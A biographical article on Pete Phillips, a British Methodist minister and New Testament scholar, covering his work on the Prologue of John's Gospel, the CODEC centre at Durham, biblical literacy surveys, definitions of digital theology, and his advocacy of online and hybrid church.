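# Pete Phillips: New Testament scholar, Methodist minister and digital theologian

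## Training, Methodist ministry and work on John's Gospel

Peter (Pete) Phillips is a British Methodist minister and New Testament scholar who helped found digital theology, an academic subject in which theologians examine digital culture and let it change how they do theology. He began as a minister in the East Midlands, and from the mid-1990s he taught New Testament at Cliff College, a Methodist college in Derbyshire. In 2008 he moved to St John's College, Durham, to develop CODEC, a research project that became a centre of Durham University in 2015. After Durham he was Head of Digital Theology at the broadcaster Premier Christian Media and directed the master's course in the subject at Spurgeon's College, a Baptist college in London. He returned to Cliff in November 2025 to lead a new Centre for Digital Theology, Mission and Practice, a part-time post, according to Cliff College's *Appointment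 of Rev Dr Peter Phillips*.

### Education and early teaching

Phillips took a degree in Latin and Greek at Aberystwyth in 1987, then a diploma in theology and an MA in biblical studies at Bristol in 1990–91. These dates come from *Peter Phillips*, his profile page at Wesley House, a Methodist college in Cambridge where he supervises research. He also trained for the ministry in Bristol, at Wesley College. According to Thames Valley Methodist Circuit's *Rev Dr Pete Phillips*, he completed his doctorate while he was New Testament tutor at Cliff College. Sheffield awarded it in 2004 for a thesis on the opening of John's Gospel. He was also Director of Undergraduate Studies at Cliff.

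One of Phillips's first jobs as a lecturer was to lay the cabling for the college's staff computer network. He did it as an amateur who had tinkered with home computers since the ZX80 and the VIC-20. Servers and PCs followed. He wrote most of his thesis on an Amstrad word processor. He describes all this in his profile for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, to show that his scholarship had always developed alongside the digital revolution. He wrote the profile some six years after joining CODEC, when he had reason to look for such a connection. The thesis itself is a work of literary theory and Greek exegesis and has nothing to do with computers.

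### Minister and church officer

The British Methodist Church stations its ministers, assigning each of them to an appointment. This is usually in a circuit, a group of neighbouring churches that share their ministers, but it can also be in a college. In the Methodist Church's *Connexional Council, part 1* (2026), the Council, which is the Church's trustee body, recommended that the President of the Conference station Phillips at Cliff from 1 November 2025 "alongside his appointment in the Thames Valley Circuit". Teaching in a church college therefore counts as ministry, and a minister can hold two part-time appointments. Phillips has pastoral charge of two churches in Maidenhead as a half-time circuit minister. He divided his time in a similar way when he arrived in Durham. Durham University's *Dr Peter Phillips* records part-time work for CODEC, some New Testament teaching at Cranmer Hall,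 and a half-time post as Secretary of the Methodist Church's Faith and Order Committee.

That committee advises the Conference, the Church's governing assembly, on doctrine and worship. In the Methodist Church's *Faith and Order Committee* (2023), its members described their task as helping to ensure that what the Church says and does is true to its own self-understanding and purpose. They read draft reports from other parts of the Church before the Conference votes on them, and they also write their own. A 2008 briefing paper, printed in the Methodist Church's *Faith and Order*, plays down the idea of a doctrinal police force and emphasises giving advice early, while a document can still be changed.

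The Secretary acts as the committee's executive officer between meetings. He answers queries about publications, forms of service and the use of church buildings, and consults specialists when he needs them. The Methodist Church's *The Work of the Faith and Order Committee 2010-11* (2011), which names Phillips as its contact, gives a fair idea of the work. In 2009 the Conference had asked whether the Church could ordain presbyters (its ordinary ministers) and deacons in a single service. The committee drafted one, and the Church used it at Winchester Cathedral in June 2010. The comments were mixed, and some people found the service too long and the two orders of ministry hard to tell apart. The committee then advised keeping the two rites separate, and the Conference agreed. The year's smaller items included one headed "Twitter Communion", which raised a question that Phillips later argued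 over at length during the pandemic.

Phillips was Secretary of the Faith and Order Committee by March 2009, when he signed the Methodist Church's *Faith and Order Committee Report* (2009). He had left by April 2015, when Nicola Price-Tebbutt signed the Church's *Faith and Order Committee Report to the Methodist Council 2015* (2015). He has since returned as the committee's chair, according to a 2026 author note on Salt&Light, a Christian website in Singapore. The Church's *Chair of the Faith and Order Committee* (2026) advertised the unpaid post in February 2026 for a term of up to six years from 1 September, so his term presumably dates from then.

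### *The Prologue of the Fourth Gospel*

John's Gospel opens with an eighteen-verse Prologue, which begins "In the beginning was the Word". "Word" translates the Greek *logos*, which also means speech or reason, and which Christians identify with Christ. Scholars have long asked where the evangelist found the term. The candidates include the Stoic idea of a reason that orders the universe, the figure of Wisdom in Jewish writing, and the word by which God creates in Genesis. In *The prologue of the Fourth Gospel*, a revision of his Sheffield thesis, Phillips (2006) instead asked what a first-time reader can know at each point in these verses, and what the author gains by withholding the rest.

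He called his method sequential disclosure. The interpreter reads the text phrase by phrase, using only what the author has supplied so far and what a reader would bring to the words from outside the text. The interpreter leaves an ambiguous term open until the author settles its meaning.

The method draws on three theorists of reading. Wolfgang Iser, a German literary critic, argued that every narrative contains gaps and that readers make meaning by filling them. Catherine Emmott, a linguist, studied how readers carry a mental model of a story from sentence to sentence and revise it as new information comes in. Umberto Eco, the Italian semiotician and novelist, held that an author writes for a "model reader" with certain knowledge, and can also build up that knowledge as the text goes along. If they are right, the order in which an author releases information is part of the text's meaning,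 and an interpreter who ignores that order misses some of that meaning.

Phillips thought that most commentators go through John verse by verse but already explain the Word at verse 1 by drawing on verse 14, the rest of the Gospel or Jewish philosophy. He called this metatextual gap-filling and objected that it settles ambiguities too soon and so produces "what is, in effect, a new text". The fullest discussion of the argument is a ten-page review by Bob Swift from 2009, which shares the book's title, *The Prologue of the Fourth Gospel*. Swift, a former hospice chaplain writing for an American evangelical journal, thought the warning was as useful to preachers as to scholars, since people seldom notice when they import ideas into a passage.

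Phillips linked this account of reading to the idea of an antilanguage, the linguists' term for the private speech of a group. Many scholars suppose that a distinct early Christian circle, the Johannine community, stood behind the Gospel and used ordinary words such as light, life and world in special senses. Phillips argued that the Prologue's author used this antilanguage to introduce outsiders to the group, although they could not at first follow it. In his reading, the author opens with a word that almost any reader of Greek would recognise, whether Jew, Stoic or pagan, and lets each of them assume its familiar meaning. The author then changes that meaning by stages, a process Phillips calls resemanticisation. By the end, the outsider has learned the group's vocabulary and can decide whether to join.

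The process relies on two rhetorical devices, repetition and irony. Repetition develops the thought gradually, as a word gains a little more meaning each time it returns. Irony lets the reader understand more than the characters do. In chapter 6, for instance, a crowd objects that Jesus cannot have come down from heaven because they know his father and mother. Someone who has read the Prologue knows where he came from and has already taken the author's side.

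### Reading the eighteen verses in order

In verse 1 the reader learns that the Word existed in the beginning, was with God, and was God. A Jewish reader will think of Genesis, which begins with the same two words in Greek. A Stoic may take the verse as a statement about cosmic reason. The phrase usually translated "with God" can also mean "towards God", and Phillips, like Erasmus, takes it to suggest conversation. In the last clause "God" has no article in Greek, which allows the paraphrase "what God was, the Word was". So the reader knows that the Word is distinct from God but fully shares what God is. Nothing yet shows that the Word is a person, let alone a named human being, and both the Jew and the Stoic can read on without giving up any belief.

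Verses 3 to 5 associate the Word with life and light, and contrast these with darkness. Phillips describes Word, God, life and light as a matrix of linked terms. Verse 6 introduces John the Baptist, but the author at once denies that he is the light. By verse 11 something has come into the world and its own people have refused it. In verses 12 and 13 those who do receive it become children of God, so the author presents readers with an offer before they know whose it is.

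Verse 14 reads, "The Word became flesh and lived among us, and we have seen his glory." The reader now learns that the Word is a human being, that he lived at a particular time and that witnesses saw him, but does not yet learn his name. A Stoic who was content with verse 1 cannot accept this one, because cosmic reason does not live in a particular place. The verse also introduces "we", the group whose language the reader has been picking up.

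The author names Jesus Christ in verse 17, setting the law, which came through Moses, beside the grace and truth that came through him. In verse 18 the author adds that no one has ever seen God and that the only Son has made him known. Readers can now substitute a person for the word in verse 1. The author never again uses *logos* in that sense. Phillips concluded that it had served its purpose and that the Gospel contains no doctrine of the Logos at all: "The Gospel only has Christology." Scholars who search for the source of a heavenly being called the Logos reminded him of the tailors in "The Emperor's New Clothes".

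The walk-through shows that the text can be read this way, but it is weaker evidence that the author intended such a reading. The Gospel's earliest audience may have been mostly Christians, who would have known from the first line whom the Word stood for and felt no suspense. Phillips partly answered this objection by saying that he was not trying to recover real readers, only to follow the text's strategy as it unfolds. Yet he also held that John wrote above all to win converts, which is a claim about real people. The conspicuous delay in naming Jesus fits that claim well, but a hymn that a congregation already knew by heart might also delay the name.

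### What reviewers made of it

Séan Kealy published a two-page review of the book in the *Catholic Biblical Quarterly* in 2007, and John Painter, an Australian specialist on John, reviewed it for the *Review of Biblical Literature* the following year. Swift tested the exegesis passage by passage and judged that Phillips had largely carried out his own method. He called the conclusions about *logos* surprising and almost certainly correct. Swift found the book's 86 pages on the eighteen verses more thorough than most commentaries, though Phillips called the exegesis partial because it leaves out questions of source and textual history.

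Swift objected mainly to Phillips's claim, in discussing verses 12 and 13, that people become children of God through "continuous" or "persistent" belief. He argued that nothing in the text up to that point supplies either adjective, that Phillips never examines the Greek verb for believing, and that the passage describes a birth, which is an event. Swift said that on this one subject Phillips did exactly what he condemned in other commentators.

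Swift had a stake in the matter because he was writing for the Free Grace movement, whose members hold that a single act of faith secures eternal life, whether or not the believer perseveres. He also omits the best evidence for Phillips's view, which is that "those who believe" in verse 12 is a present participle in Greek, a form that often, though by no means always, marks continuing action. But as Swift reports the passage, Phillips didn't use this evidence either, so the charge of inconsistency holds even if Phillips's view of faith is right.

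Most modern translators render the phrase in verse 16 as "grace upon grace", meaning one gift added to another. Phillips took it to mean an exchange, one grace in place of another, and explained it from the contrast with Moses in verse 17. He followed a 1988 article by Ruth Edwards, who examined the few supposed cases of the Greek preposition *anti* meaning "upon" and found none of them valid. Phillips's reviewer, Swift, did not fully accept the translation but was persuaded that the majority view needed rethinking. The verse is also a good case for the method, because the Gospel's author explains the phrase in the next verse, which begins with "for".

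### The dispute over deep incarnation

Phillips returned to verse 14 in 2023, this time arguing against Niels Gregersen, a Danish theologian who writes on religion and science. Both had spoken at a conference in Birmingham in 2022, where Gregersen lectured on deep incarnation, the view that in Christ God joined himself to the whole material world, not only to one human being.

Gregersen argues from the infinity of God. If God has no limits, nothing lies outside God, and God already embraces every creature. Gregersen then describes creation in terms of information. God creates by making differences, as when Genesis separates light from darkness, and the Logos is the pattern that gives created things their form. The Logos has therefore been present in all matter from the start. Gregersen reads "flesh" in John's statement that the Word became flesh broadly, as materiality. The body of Jesus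 was made of the same dust as the stars, and by taking it on God also took on the life of foxes, sparrows and grass. On this view, Jesus is the small-scale form of a relation between God and matter that holds everywhere. The view has roots in Stoic thought and in Augustine and Bonaventure, and it includes the rest of nature in a story that Christians have mostly told about human beings.

Phillips's objection starts from the evangelist's choice of verbs, which switches from *was* in the opening verses to *egeneto*, "became", in verse 14. Phillips reads this as a change of state at a definite moment, and he asked what the Logos could become if it was already joined to all matter. He put the same question to the American theologian Robert Jenson, who held that the Logos had never been without flesh. The incarnation would then be superfluous, he argued, as would most of the Gospel story. Phillips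 thought that Gregersen's scheme left Jesus's ministry with little purpose and the crucifixion without meaning. He also sided with the New Testament scholar Richard Bauckham and the physicist-priest John Polkinghorne, who had complained, in a volume of essays that Gregersen edited in 2015, that a God stretched across the universe in this way hardly seems personal.

The verb alone is not enough to prove that argument. John uses *egeneto* in verse 3 for the making of all things and in verse 6 for the arrival of the Baptist, so it is not a technical term for incarnation. Gregersen could accept that something new happened at verse 14 and still say that the Word became matter in general. The noun "flesh" is more of a problem for him. In the Hebrew Bible, "all flesh" sometimes includes animals, which supports his view of the foxes and the sparrows, but it does not include stars.

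In his 2006 book, Phillips made fun of scholars who found a cosmic being behind the word *logos*. By 2023 he was willing to describe the Logos as divine information that shapes creation, and he wanted Gregersen's project to continue and to incorporate the life and teaching of Jesus. He still believed that the Prologue leads to a particular man, Jesus, and that John's Logos cannot be explained without him.

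Gregersen had already answered critics of this kind in the 2015 volume. He said they concentrated too much on the person of Jesus, when two centuries of historical research had shown how little anyone can know about Jesus's thoughts, motives or inner relation to God. That is a fair reply to a theologian who bases a doctrine on Jesus's state of mind, but a much weaker one to an argument from the order of the text. A reader who knows nothing of Jesus's inner life can still see that John mentions the Baptist both before and after verse 14 and names Jesus in verse 17.

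## Durham: CODEC and the definition of digital theology

When Phillips moved to Durham in 2008, he joined a project that two other Methodist ministers had started. Cliff College now credits him with "founding and directing" CODEC, but in *The CODEC Research Project* (2011) Phillips named its pioneers as David Wilkinson, who became Principal of St John's College, and Brian Brown, the creator of the animated series *The Storykeepers*. The Joseph Rank Trust had given £80,000 for research on biblical literacy (what people know of the Bible and how they use it) in a culture dominated by the media. Phillips was on secondment to the project by the launch in September 2008.

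The name comes from engineering, where a codec is a device that converts data from one format to another, such as analogue to digital. Phillips put the project's question in similar terms, asking how Christians could communicate an ancient faith in a digital world and whether that faith demands a more embodied life than the digital world offers.

Accounts also differ on when the project became a university centre. *Defining Digital Theology* (Phillips, Schiefelbein-Guerrero and Kurlberg, 2019) dates the centre's formal start to 2014, but according to Phillips's staff profile at Durham University, CODEC became "a full Research Centre" in July 2015. The word "full" may mean that the centre was recognised in two stages, since Phillips already called CODEC a research centre in his profile for The Conversation, from about 2014. By the time of the Durham profile, he was its full-time director,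 with four research fellows, an administrator and about £750,000 raised from funders. He is therefore better described as the founder of the centre than of the original project.

### The National Biblical Literacy Survey

Brown's survey of Bible knowledge was well under way when Phillips arrived. Brown had raised the money for professional interviewers, but members of his family did much of the data entry in their spare time. In November and December 2008 the interviewers stopped people in streets and shopping centres at nine places in England and Wales and took them into nearby halls to talk about the Bible for over half an hour. They interviewed at least 100 people in each place, with quotas only for age and gender. The British Religion in Numbers (BRIN) database gives the total as 913 adults aged 16 to 65.

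Three-quarters of respondents said they owned a Bible, but only 18 per cent had read it in the past week. It had never been significant to 47 per cent of them, rising to 70 per cent among those aged 16 to 24. They knew the most famous episodes fairly well, with 83 per cent able to say something accurate about the Crucifixion and 73 per cent about David and Goliath. They did much worse on the parables, as 62 per cent could say nothing about the Prodigal Son and 60 per cent nothing about the Good Samaritan. Only 21 per cent could say anything accurate about Abraham. Nearly half had seen *Joseph and his Amazing Technicolor Dreamcoat* on stage or screen, and Phillips thought that people often knew the Bible through films and shows.

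He also noticed that most of them expected the Bible's readers to be vicars, nuns, theology students and other people they thought holier than themselves. Phillips concluded that the public had come to believe it needed somebody else to explain the book.

It is risky to apply the percentages from these 913 people to the whole country. The interviewers worked only in urban centres and talked to nobody over 65. They set no quota for religion, so churchgoers may have been over- or under-represented. People who agree to interrupt a shopping trip for half an hour to discuss the Bible may also differ from those who refuse. BRIN classes the study as a local survey.

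A single survey cannot show a decline either. Phillips admitted that nobody had repeated any of the recent surveys over time, but he thought they seemed to show conclusively that society was losing its knowledge of the Bible. Better evidence came later from the historian Clive Field, whose *Is the Bible Becoming a Closed Book?* (2014) compared 123 national surveys taken since the Second World War and found that people saw the Bible as less and less relevant to their lives. Phillips accepted Field's account of decline, but students in the master's module that CODEC developed from its own survey also asked whether low biblical literacy had been normal for most of the Church's history, which would make the present less alarming.

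CODEC's work on preaching had a similar weakness, because the team surveyed only people who still attended church. In 2009 they gave a short questionnaire to congregations at 19 churches and reported that up to 96 per cent of respondents looked forward to the sermon frequently or sometimes.

### BigBible and the discipleship portal

The survey led CODEC into practical work with churches. Bex Lewis, based at Premier in London, ran the BigBible project, which extended a Bible-reading scheme from the north-east of England nationwide. In Lent 2011, house groups around the country read Tom Wright's *Luke for Lent*, downloaded notes and videos from CODEC and sent their responses to the website. Lewis also wrote a daily blog of good news stories about the Bible, to counter what Phillips called its poor PR on the internet. The Jerusalem Trust, a large funder of Christian work, supported the project,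 which ran for more than seven years.

In 2014 the same trust invited CODEC to bid for a second project, an online portal for resources on discipleship, or how to live as a Christian. Over three years the team worked with more than 600 providers, whose materials people could download, mostly for free. In June 2017 Cranmer Hall's *CODEC Vacancy* was still advertising for a research fellow to maintain the site, discipleshiptrove.com, and analyse how people used it. By the end of the year the team had concluded that too few people were visiting and decided to close the site.

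Phillips and colleagues openly reported that the portal had failed but gave no visitor numbers, so their account does not show how badly it failed or why. The number of providers shows only that organisations were willing to supply material. The portal may have failed because it had to attract individuals to a catalogue, whereas BigBible had begun with groups that were already meeting to read one book.

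### Digital millennials and the Bible on a screen

CODEC's next large survey had a much better sample. For Bible Society's *Digital Millennials and the Bible* (2018), CODEC designed the questions and the polling company ComRes put them to an online panel in November 2016. ComRes questioned 2,015 people aged 18 to 35 and kept the 1,942 who owned a phone or tablet and used social media at least weekly (the book that followed gives 1,943). This excluded only 4 per cent of the age group, so "digital millennials" were practically all millennials. ComRes weighted the answers to match the national population.

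In *The Bible and Digital Millennials*, Ford, Mann and Phillips (2019) described the typical attitude to the Bible among those surveyed as "qualified indifference". They found that 38 per cent felt positive about it, 40 per cent neutral and 16 per cent negative. Asked what question about the Bible they would put to God, 58 per cent had nothing meaningful to ask. Half of the non-religious were neutral about the Bible, but 60 per cent rejected the statement that it should have supreme authority in their lives. Ford and colleagues inferred that people tolerate the Bible as long as it makes no demands on them. Men were slightly more likely than women (14 per cent to 10) to call their relationship with the Bible close or exciting, which surprised the researchers because most studies find women more religious.

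Some of the questions were odd. The researchers asked people about their "relationship" with the Bible, using answers taken from Facebook's list of relationship statuses, and 62 per cent said they had little or none. Ford and colleagues conceded that some people may not think of a book in that way. The researchers also showed people a picture of a printed Bible and a picture of one on a smartphone. The printed one was preferred by 47 per cent and the phone by 28 per cent. The main reason people gave for choosing the phone was that it looked nice, so the question partly measured taste in pictures. But 58 per cent said they read most of their books in print, so the preference for print was probably real.

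One-third of the sample saw Bible verses on social media at least monthly, and the most common reaction was to ignore them. Bible Society concluded that personal contact may usually work better than digital contact. This was awkward for a project like CODEC, although the survey had not compared the two kinds of contact.

Phillips had meanwhile been asking how screens affect reading. *The Pixelated Text* (2018) begins by widening the idea of biblical literacy. Most medieval Christians met the Bible through sermons, processions, plays and pictures, and he thought counting only reading as biblical literacy was a Protestant habit. By his wider definition, a film about Noah or a verse on Instagram also keeps the Bible in circulation.

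He still took the case against screens seriously. People who read "under glass", as he put it, tend to skim and hunt for facts, and seldom follow a narrative or notice its context. That would be a serious loss for anyone who thinks, like Phillips in his work on John, that readers learn from the order in which a text presents its material. He also asked which parts of the Bible people share. CODEC had collected more than a dozen lists of the most tweeted verses, compiled over several years by the popular Bible app YouVersion and other digital publishers. Phillips saw a gradual move from verses that state a doctrine to verses that offer comfort. He thought social media amplified a change that sociologists had already found in religion at large, because comforting posts attract attention. The idea is plausible, but it would be hard for other scholars to check because Phillips did not explain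 how he had sorted the verses.

He was also careless with the new survey, writing that most respondents had answered "don't know" when asked which words they associated with the Bible. In the published figures, 13 per cent said that none of the listed words applied, as many as chose "Word of God" first.

Phillips ended hopefully, saying that critics had warned about every new technology since Socrates complained of writing and that the gains in creativity and research were "well worth the risk". In *The People of the Screen*, a thesis completed at Durham the next year, Dyer (2019) found that smartphones led evangelical readers to read the Bible on more days but to understand less of it than they did in print, which supported both Phillips's hope and his worry.

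### The master's degree

CODEC's MA in Digital Theology took its first students in September 2017. Durham University advertised it as the first degree of its kind in the world. Students took one core module on digital theology and another on "digitally mediated Christianity", which covered topics such as Bible apps and online worship. They also took a research methods module and an optional module, and wrote a dissertation. They could study full-time for a year or part-time for two or three, and by 2019–20 Durham also offered the course by distance learning.

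In Times Higher Education's *Digital theology MA asks* (2017), Phillips listed some of the questions for the course: "Can Facebook be your church? And can you have sacraments online?" He also wanted students to consider why people made in the image of God behave so badly in comment sections. He expected most students to be ministers, or Christians in the digital industry who wanted to connect their work with their faith. Phillips told Adeogun, in *World's first MA in Digital Theology being offered at Durham University*, that theology should both help shape digital culture and protect people against it. According to Durham University's *MA in Digital Theology*, Cranmer Hall, the part of St John's that ran the degree, later discontinued it, and the centre moved it to another institution.

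### Four levels of digital theology

By then Phillips had a degree and a research centre named after digital theology, a subject few people could define. In 2011 he had used the term "somewhat loosely" for research on the effects of living with digital technology. A few years later he called it "simply theology done purposefully in a digital context", which left the work of a digital theologian largely undefined. In 2019 he and two colleagues, Kyle Schiefelbein-Guerrero and Jonas Kurlberg, proposed four levels of digital theology.

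At the first level, DT1, teachers use digital technology to deliver theology as a traditional academic subject. The example given is the online course. More than half of the accredited theological schools in the United States and Canada had permission to offer six or more online courses. A lecturer can teach a course on Augustine online without changing its content.

DT2 is research that digital tools or digital culture make possible, though the questions it asks may be old ones. Anthony-Paul Cooper, for instance, used social media to find new churches, which he could then study by ordinary means such as offline surveys.

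DT3 is "intentional, sustained and reflexive theologically-resourced engagement with digitality". Digitality is the condition of living in a culture that digital technology shapes throughout. "Reflexive" is the important word, because it means that theologians use their doctrines to examine digital culture and also re-examine those doctrines in light of it. Schiefelbein-Guerrero had studied whether pastoral care online can cross geographical and religious boundaries. A theologian working at the level of DT3 would ask how a social network affects the Christian idea of a neighbour, and how someone who takes that idea seriously should behave on the network.

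In DT4, theologians judge digital culture's effects on society by Christian ethics. Phillips and his colleagues call this a prophetic reappraisal of digital culture and cite Eric Stoddart's work on surveillance. They add that theologians have no monopoly on moral reasoning and can contribute to the public debate but not offer complete solutions.

Phillips and colleagues said that CODEC aimed at DT3 because there theology and digital culture influence each other. They compared the work to a particle collider in which theologians, coders, artists and entrepreneurs bring the two together at high speed to see what happens. This only partly describes CODEC's actual work. The distance-learning degree belongs to DT1 and the millennials survey to DT2, and Phillips and colleagues themselves said that CODEC was still heavily involved in ethnography, the close observation of how people live.

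The levels are also less distinct than the numbering suggests. The article describes DT4 as an extension of DT3. Its closing list of aims for DT3 includes using technology to improve the study of theology and offering a prophetic reappraisal of digital culture, which it had earlier assigned to other levels. The scheme is useful for sorting research, but it does not define the boundaries of a discipline.

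### Digital religion, computation and the "big tent"

Scholars in the established field of digital religion, which examines how people practise religion through digital media, had already studied much of this. These scholars, of whom Heidi Campbell is among the best known, have long distinguished religion online, such as a church posting its service times on a website, from online religion, such as a congregation meeting to pray in a chat room. Campbell and Brian Altenhofen described four waves of research. Scholars first documented what was happening, then sorted it into types, then developed theories about it, and more recently combined these approaches to study how people mix online and offline religion.

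Phillips and colleagues admired this work and called Campbell's contribution mature and internationally important, but they replied that its purpose is sociological, while digital theologians ask about God. A sociologist can find out whether the members of an online congregation think of it as a church, but needs a theological argument to say whether they are right. The distinction is sound, though it does not divide scholars neatly. Phillips and colleagues conceded that theologians also work in digital religion, and Campbell herself had written a book, *Networked Theology*, with the theologian Stephen Garner. Phillips and colleagues cite it in a footnote but call it "Networked Religion" in the text. They also proposed digital theology as a fifth wave in Campbell and Altenhofen's scheme, which is odd because they wanted to set the subject apart from digital religion.

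Clifford Anderson, a theologian and librarian at Vanderbilt University, preferred a narrower approach. In *Digital Humanities and the Future of Theology* (2019), he defined the digital humanities as the use of computational methods on classical problems in the humanities. Although he was not defining digital theology, his definition implies that theologians who want to join the digital humanities should learn to use its tools.

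Computers can help to answer questions that one reader could never settle alone. Anderson described how the historian Lincoln Mullen searched some 10.7 million pages of American newspapers to see which Bible verses people quoted between the 1840s and the 1920s. Anderson also suggested using a computer to test an old rumour that Karl Barth's secretary, Charlotte von Kirschbaum, wrote the small-print notes in Barth's *Church Dogmatics*, by comparing the style of the notes with that of her published work. He was modest about such methods, which he said give up the richness of close reading. He was also interested in using algorithms to make new texts out of old ones.

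Anderson had complained that theologians ignored these tools. Phillips and colleagues answered that biblical scholars had been among the first to use them, and that theologians now research, write and publish digitally like everyone else. But Anderson had already asked whether everything done on a computer counts as digital humanities, and had said that biblical scholars' specialised software left them on the margins of the field. Phillips and colleagues had a better reply to Anderson's question of how the digital humanities would change the way people read and write theology. They thought DT3 was the place to find out.

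CODEC did try computational work, running John's Gospel through IBM software that detects emotion in text. Phillips did not trust the results because the team found that IBM had trained the software for marketing. Other scholars have since taken up the narrower programme under the name "computational theology". In *Compendium of Computational Theology*, Nunn and van Oorschot place their subject firmly within the digital humanities. They think disagreement about the task of digital theology is one reason research combining theology and the digital humanities has been slow to develop.

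Critics closer to home thought CODEC did too many things. Phillips and his colleagues did not name them but acknowledged that its work had become "too diverse for some". In reply they cited the idea of "big tent" digital humanities, which Claire Warwick and others at University College London had promoted. Warwick's group wanted to include libraries, museums and companies as well as academics, and to avoid strict definitions. Phillips and his colleagues said that CODEC had done the same for theology and that its critics seemed to prefer rigid, separate disciplines. They thought its range showed how much work a young subject still had to do.

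That defends interdisciplinary work, but it doesn't show that a director and four research fellows can cover preaching, surveys, film, software and doctrine. The paper's history of the centre suggests more ordinary reasons for the spread. The researchers were on their way to permanent jobs elsewhere and needed to publish in their own fields. Funding was another reason. Phillips wrote in 2011 that CODEC leaned towards projects because funders wanted results they could assess, and that grant applications constantly took the staff away from research. The discipleship portal, which occupied them for three years, began with an invitation from a funder.

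## Premier, Spurgeon's, Cliff and the case for online church

Phillips began working for Premier, a Christian media group in London, before he left Durham. *Speaker Spotlight*, Premier Digital's profile of him for the group's 2019 digital conference, lists him as both a research fellow at Durham and Premier's Head of Digital Theology. Bex Lewis had already run BigBible from Premier, and Phillips had reviewed a Premier scheme that gave free digital radios to isolated people in the north-east.

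Premier consists of a charity, Premier Christian Media Trust, and two trading companies it owns, including Premier Christian Communications. Phillips's staff page at Spurgeon's College listed his job at "Premier Christian Media", which suggests that the charity employed him. This is uncertain, though, because Premier credited his best-known project there, the Hybrid Church Charter, to Premier Christian Communications.

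The job combined journalism with training. According to Durham University's *COVID19/OnlineChurch Research Outputs*, he hosted a Premier webinar series called "From Survival to Revival" in 2020, while he was still directing the Durham centre. He also wrote for the magazine *Premier Christianity* on topics in the news, including Facebook's metaverse, Russian disinformation and a Scottish judge's ruling that the government had been wrong to close churches.

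In one of these articles, Phillips discussed the Greek word *pharmakeia*. The website BibleGateway had found that searches for the word rose by almost 200 per cent in 2021. Translators usually render it as "sorcery" in Paul's list of vices in Galatians 5:20, but it is related to the English word "pharmacy". Phillips suspected that some people had noticed this connection and concluded that Paul was condemning drug companies and their vaccines.

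He replied that Greek writers did use the word for legitimate medicine, but more often for folk remedies, witchcraft and the crime of drugging someone. The modern equivalent would be spiking a drink or selling heroin. He wrote that finding vaccine makers in the verse was like supposing that the Beefeaters at the Tower of London eat only beef. He had made much the same complaint about commentators on John, who explained a word by what it meant elsewhere.

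The correction is sound, but Phillips could have strengthened it by noting that *pharmakeia* comes straight after idolatry in Paul's list, which suggests magic more than drug abuse. A count of searches also cannot show why people made them. Phillips ended by recommending his own Greek course at Spurgeon's College.

### Spurgeon's, Maidenhead and back to Cliff

Spurgeon's had taken on Durham's MA in Digital Theology after Cranmer Hall dropped it. Premier Digital announced that the college would teach it online from 18 January 2021, with Phillips in charge, and quoted a student who was already on the course. Premier Christianity's *Dr Pete Phillips* calls the Spurgeon's degree the first of its kind in the world. Durham had made the same claim about its own course, and the claim properly belongs to that course because it started more than three years earlier.

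Phillips worked half-time at Spurgeon's, where he headed a Centre for Digital Theology and taught John's Gospel and New Testament Greek. He spent the other half of his week working for the Thames Valley Circuit. He became a trustee of the circuit on 1 September 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THAMES VALLEY METHODIST CIRCUIT*. Methodist ministers normally start new appointments on that date, so he probably became minister of High Street, Maidenhead, and St Mark's Crescent then.

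Spurgeon's closed in the summer of 2025. Its student numbers had been falling for years, and it had come to rely on a charitable foundation, which ended its support without warning on 21 July. Times Higher Education reported in *Religious college closes all degree courses after funding pulled* (2025) that the closure left more than 200 students without a college. Under the rules in the Office for Students' *Spurgeon's College closure of courses*, the college had to offer them either a chance to finish elsewhere or credit for the work they had done. Some transferred to Cliff, and Phillips began supervising them when he moved there that November.

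A benefactor's gift paid for his post at Cliff College. The college asked him to develop digital theology as units within its existing MA in Theology and Mission, and he planned a new stream of doctoral research. Digital theology had by then been based at three institutions in eight years, and it survived in good part because Phillips was willing to move with it.

### Wesley in the fields

Throughout these moves, Phillips argued that churches should treat the internet as a place to meet and worship, not only as a way to advertise. He had made the same case in a 2016 lecture to the Methodist Sacramental Fellowship, which he published that year as *Wesley's parish and the digital age?*

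The title refers to John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who wrote in 1739, "I look upon all the world as my parish." Phillips pointed out that Wesley was defending his open-air sermons around Bristol against a critic who wanted him to stay out of other clergymen's parishes, though people often take the remark to be about overseas missions. Wesley had disliked the idea of preaching outdoors until his friend George Whitefield drew him into it, and he described the step as becoming "more vile". The Bishop of Bristol told him to leave. Phillips thought that Methodists who kept the digital world off the Church's agenda were as deaf to the Holy Spirit as the bishop had been.

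Phillips wanted the Church to be "scandalously public" with its worship, and he complained that most Methodists still expected people to come to them as long as the chapel stayed open. When he went to preach at a Cambridge college, he asked whether they opened the chapel's great bronze doors during communion so that passers-by could see, but they preferred the atmosphere with the doors shut.

His programme had four parts. Digital Arminianism was named after the doctrine, held by Wesley, that God offers salvation to everyone, which Phillips extended to giving everyone a voice online. Digital field preaching meant joining local forums and Facebook groups, and digital creativity meant congregations helping to make their worship. The digital parish would include streamed services that housebound people could respond to as well as watch, pastoral visits by Skype and "remote communion", which he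 mentioned only briefly.

Wesley is a weak precedent for that last item. Phillips admitted he could find no clear case in Wesley's journal of a communion service held outside a church, chapel or meeting room. When Wesley saw one in the open air in Edinburgh, he stayed but did not admire how the Scots distributed the bread and wine. He preached in the fields but brought his converts indoors for communion. Whitefield, who gave communion to thousands at Cambuslang, near Glasgow, is a better precedent.

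Phillips was also too hopeful about who would benefit. He spoke of a global village in which all voices carry the same weight, but by his own figures about 28 per cent of disabled people did not use the internet, and neither did two thirds of people over 75, an age group that includes many Methodists.

### The Hybrid Church Charter

The pandemic closed church buildings in March 2020, and ministers who had ignored such arguments had to learn to stream. As the buildings reopened, Phillips campaigned for churches to keep streaming. In *What is Hybrid Church?*, Phillips (2021) described hybrid church as using any technology, including a building, to open up the presence of God to people. He had in mind disabled, ill and housebound people, those who work on Sundays, and those too nervous to walk into a room full of strangers.

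In a post for Premier Digital, Phillips rejected "in-person" as the opposite of "online" and preferred "onsite", because someone on Zoom is still a person. He rejected "virtual" for the same reason.

Premier Digital launched *The Hybrid Church Charter* on 25 June 2021. A church that endorses it agrees to work towards ten commitments. The church will offer services both live and on demand, and let people online contribute, lead and serve as equals, join small groups and church meetings, and vote on how the church is run. It will treat digital space as "an equally valid place" for worship and teaching, spend money on it as funds allow, and apply proper safeguarding. It will also make sure that people who cannot or will not go online miss nothing, which partly addresses the problem in the 2016 lecture.

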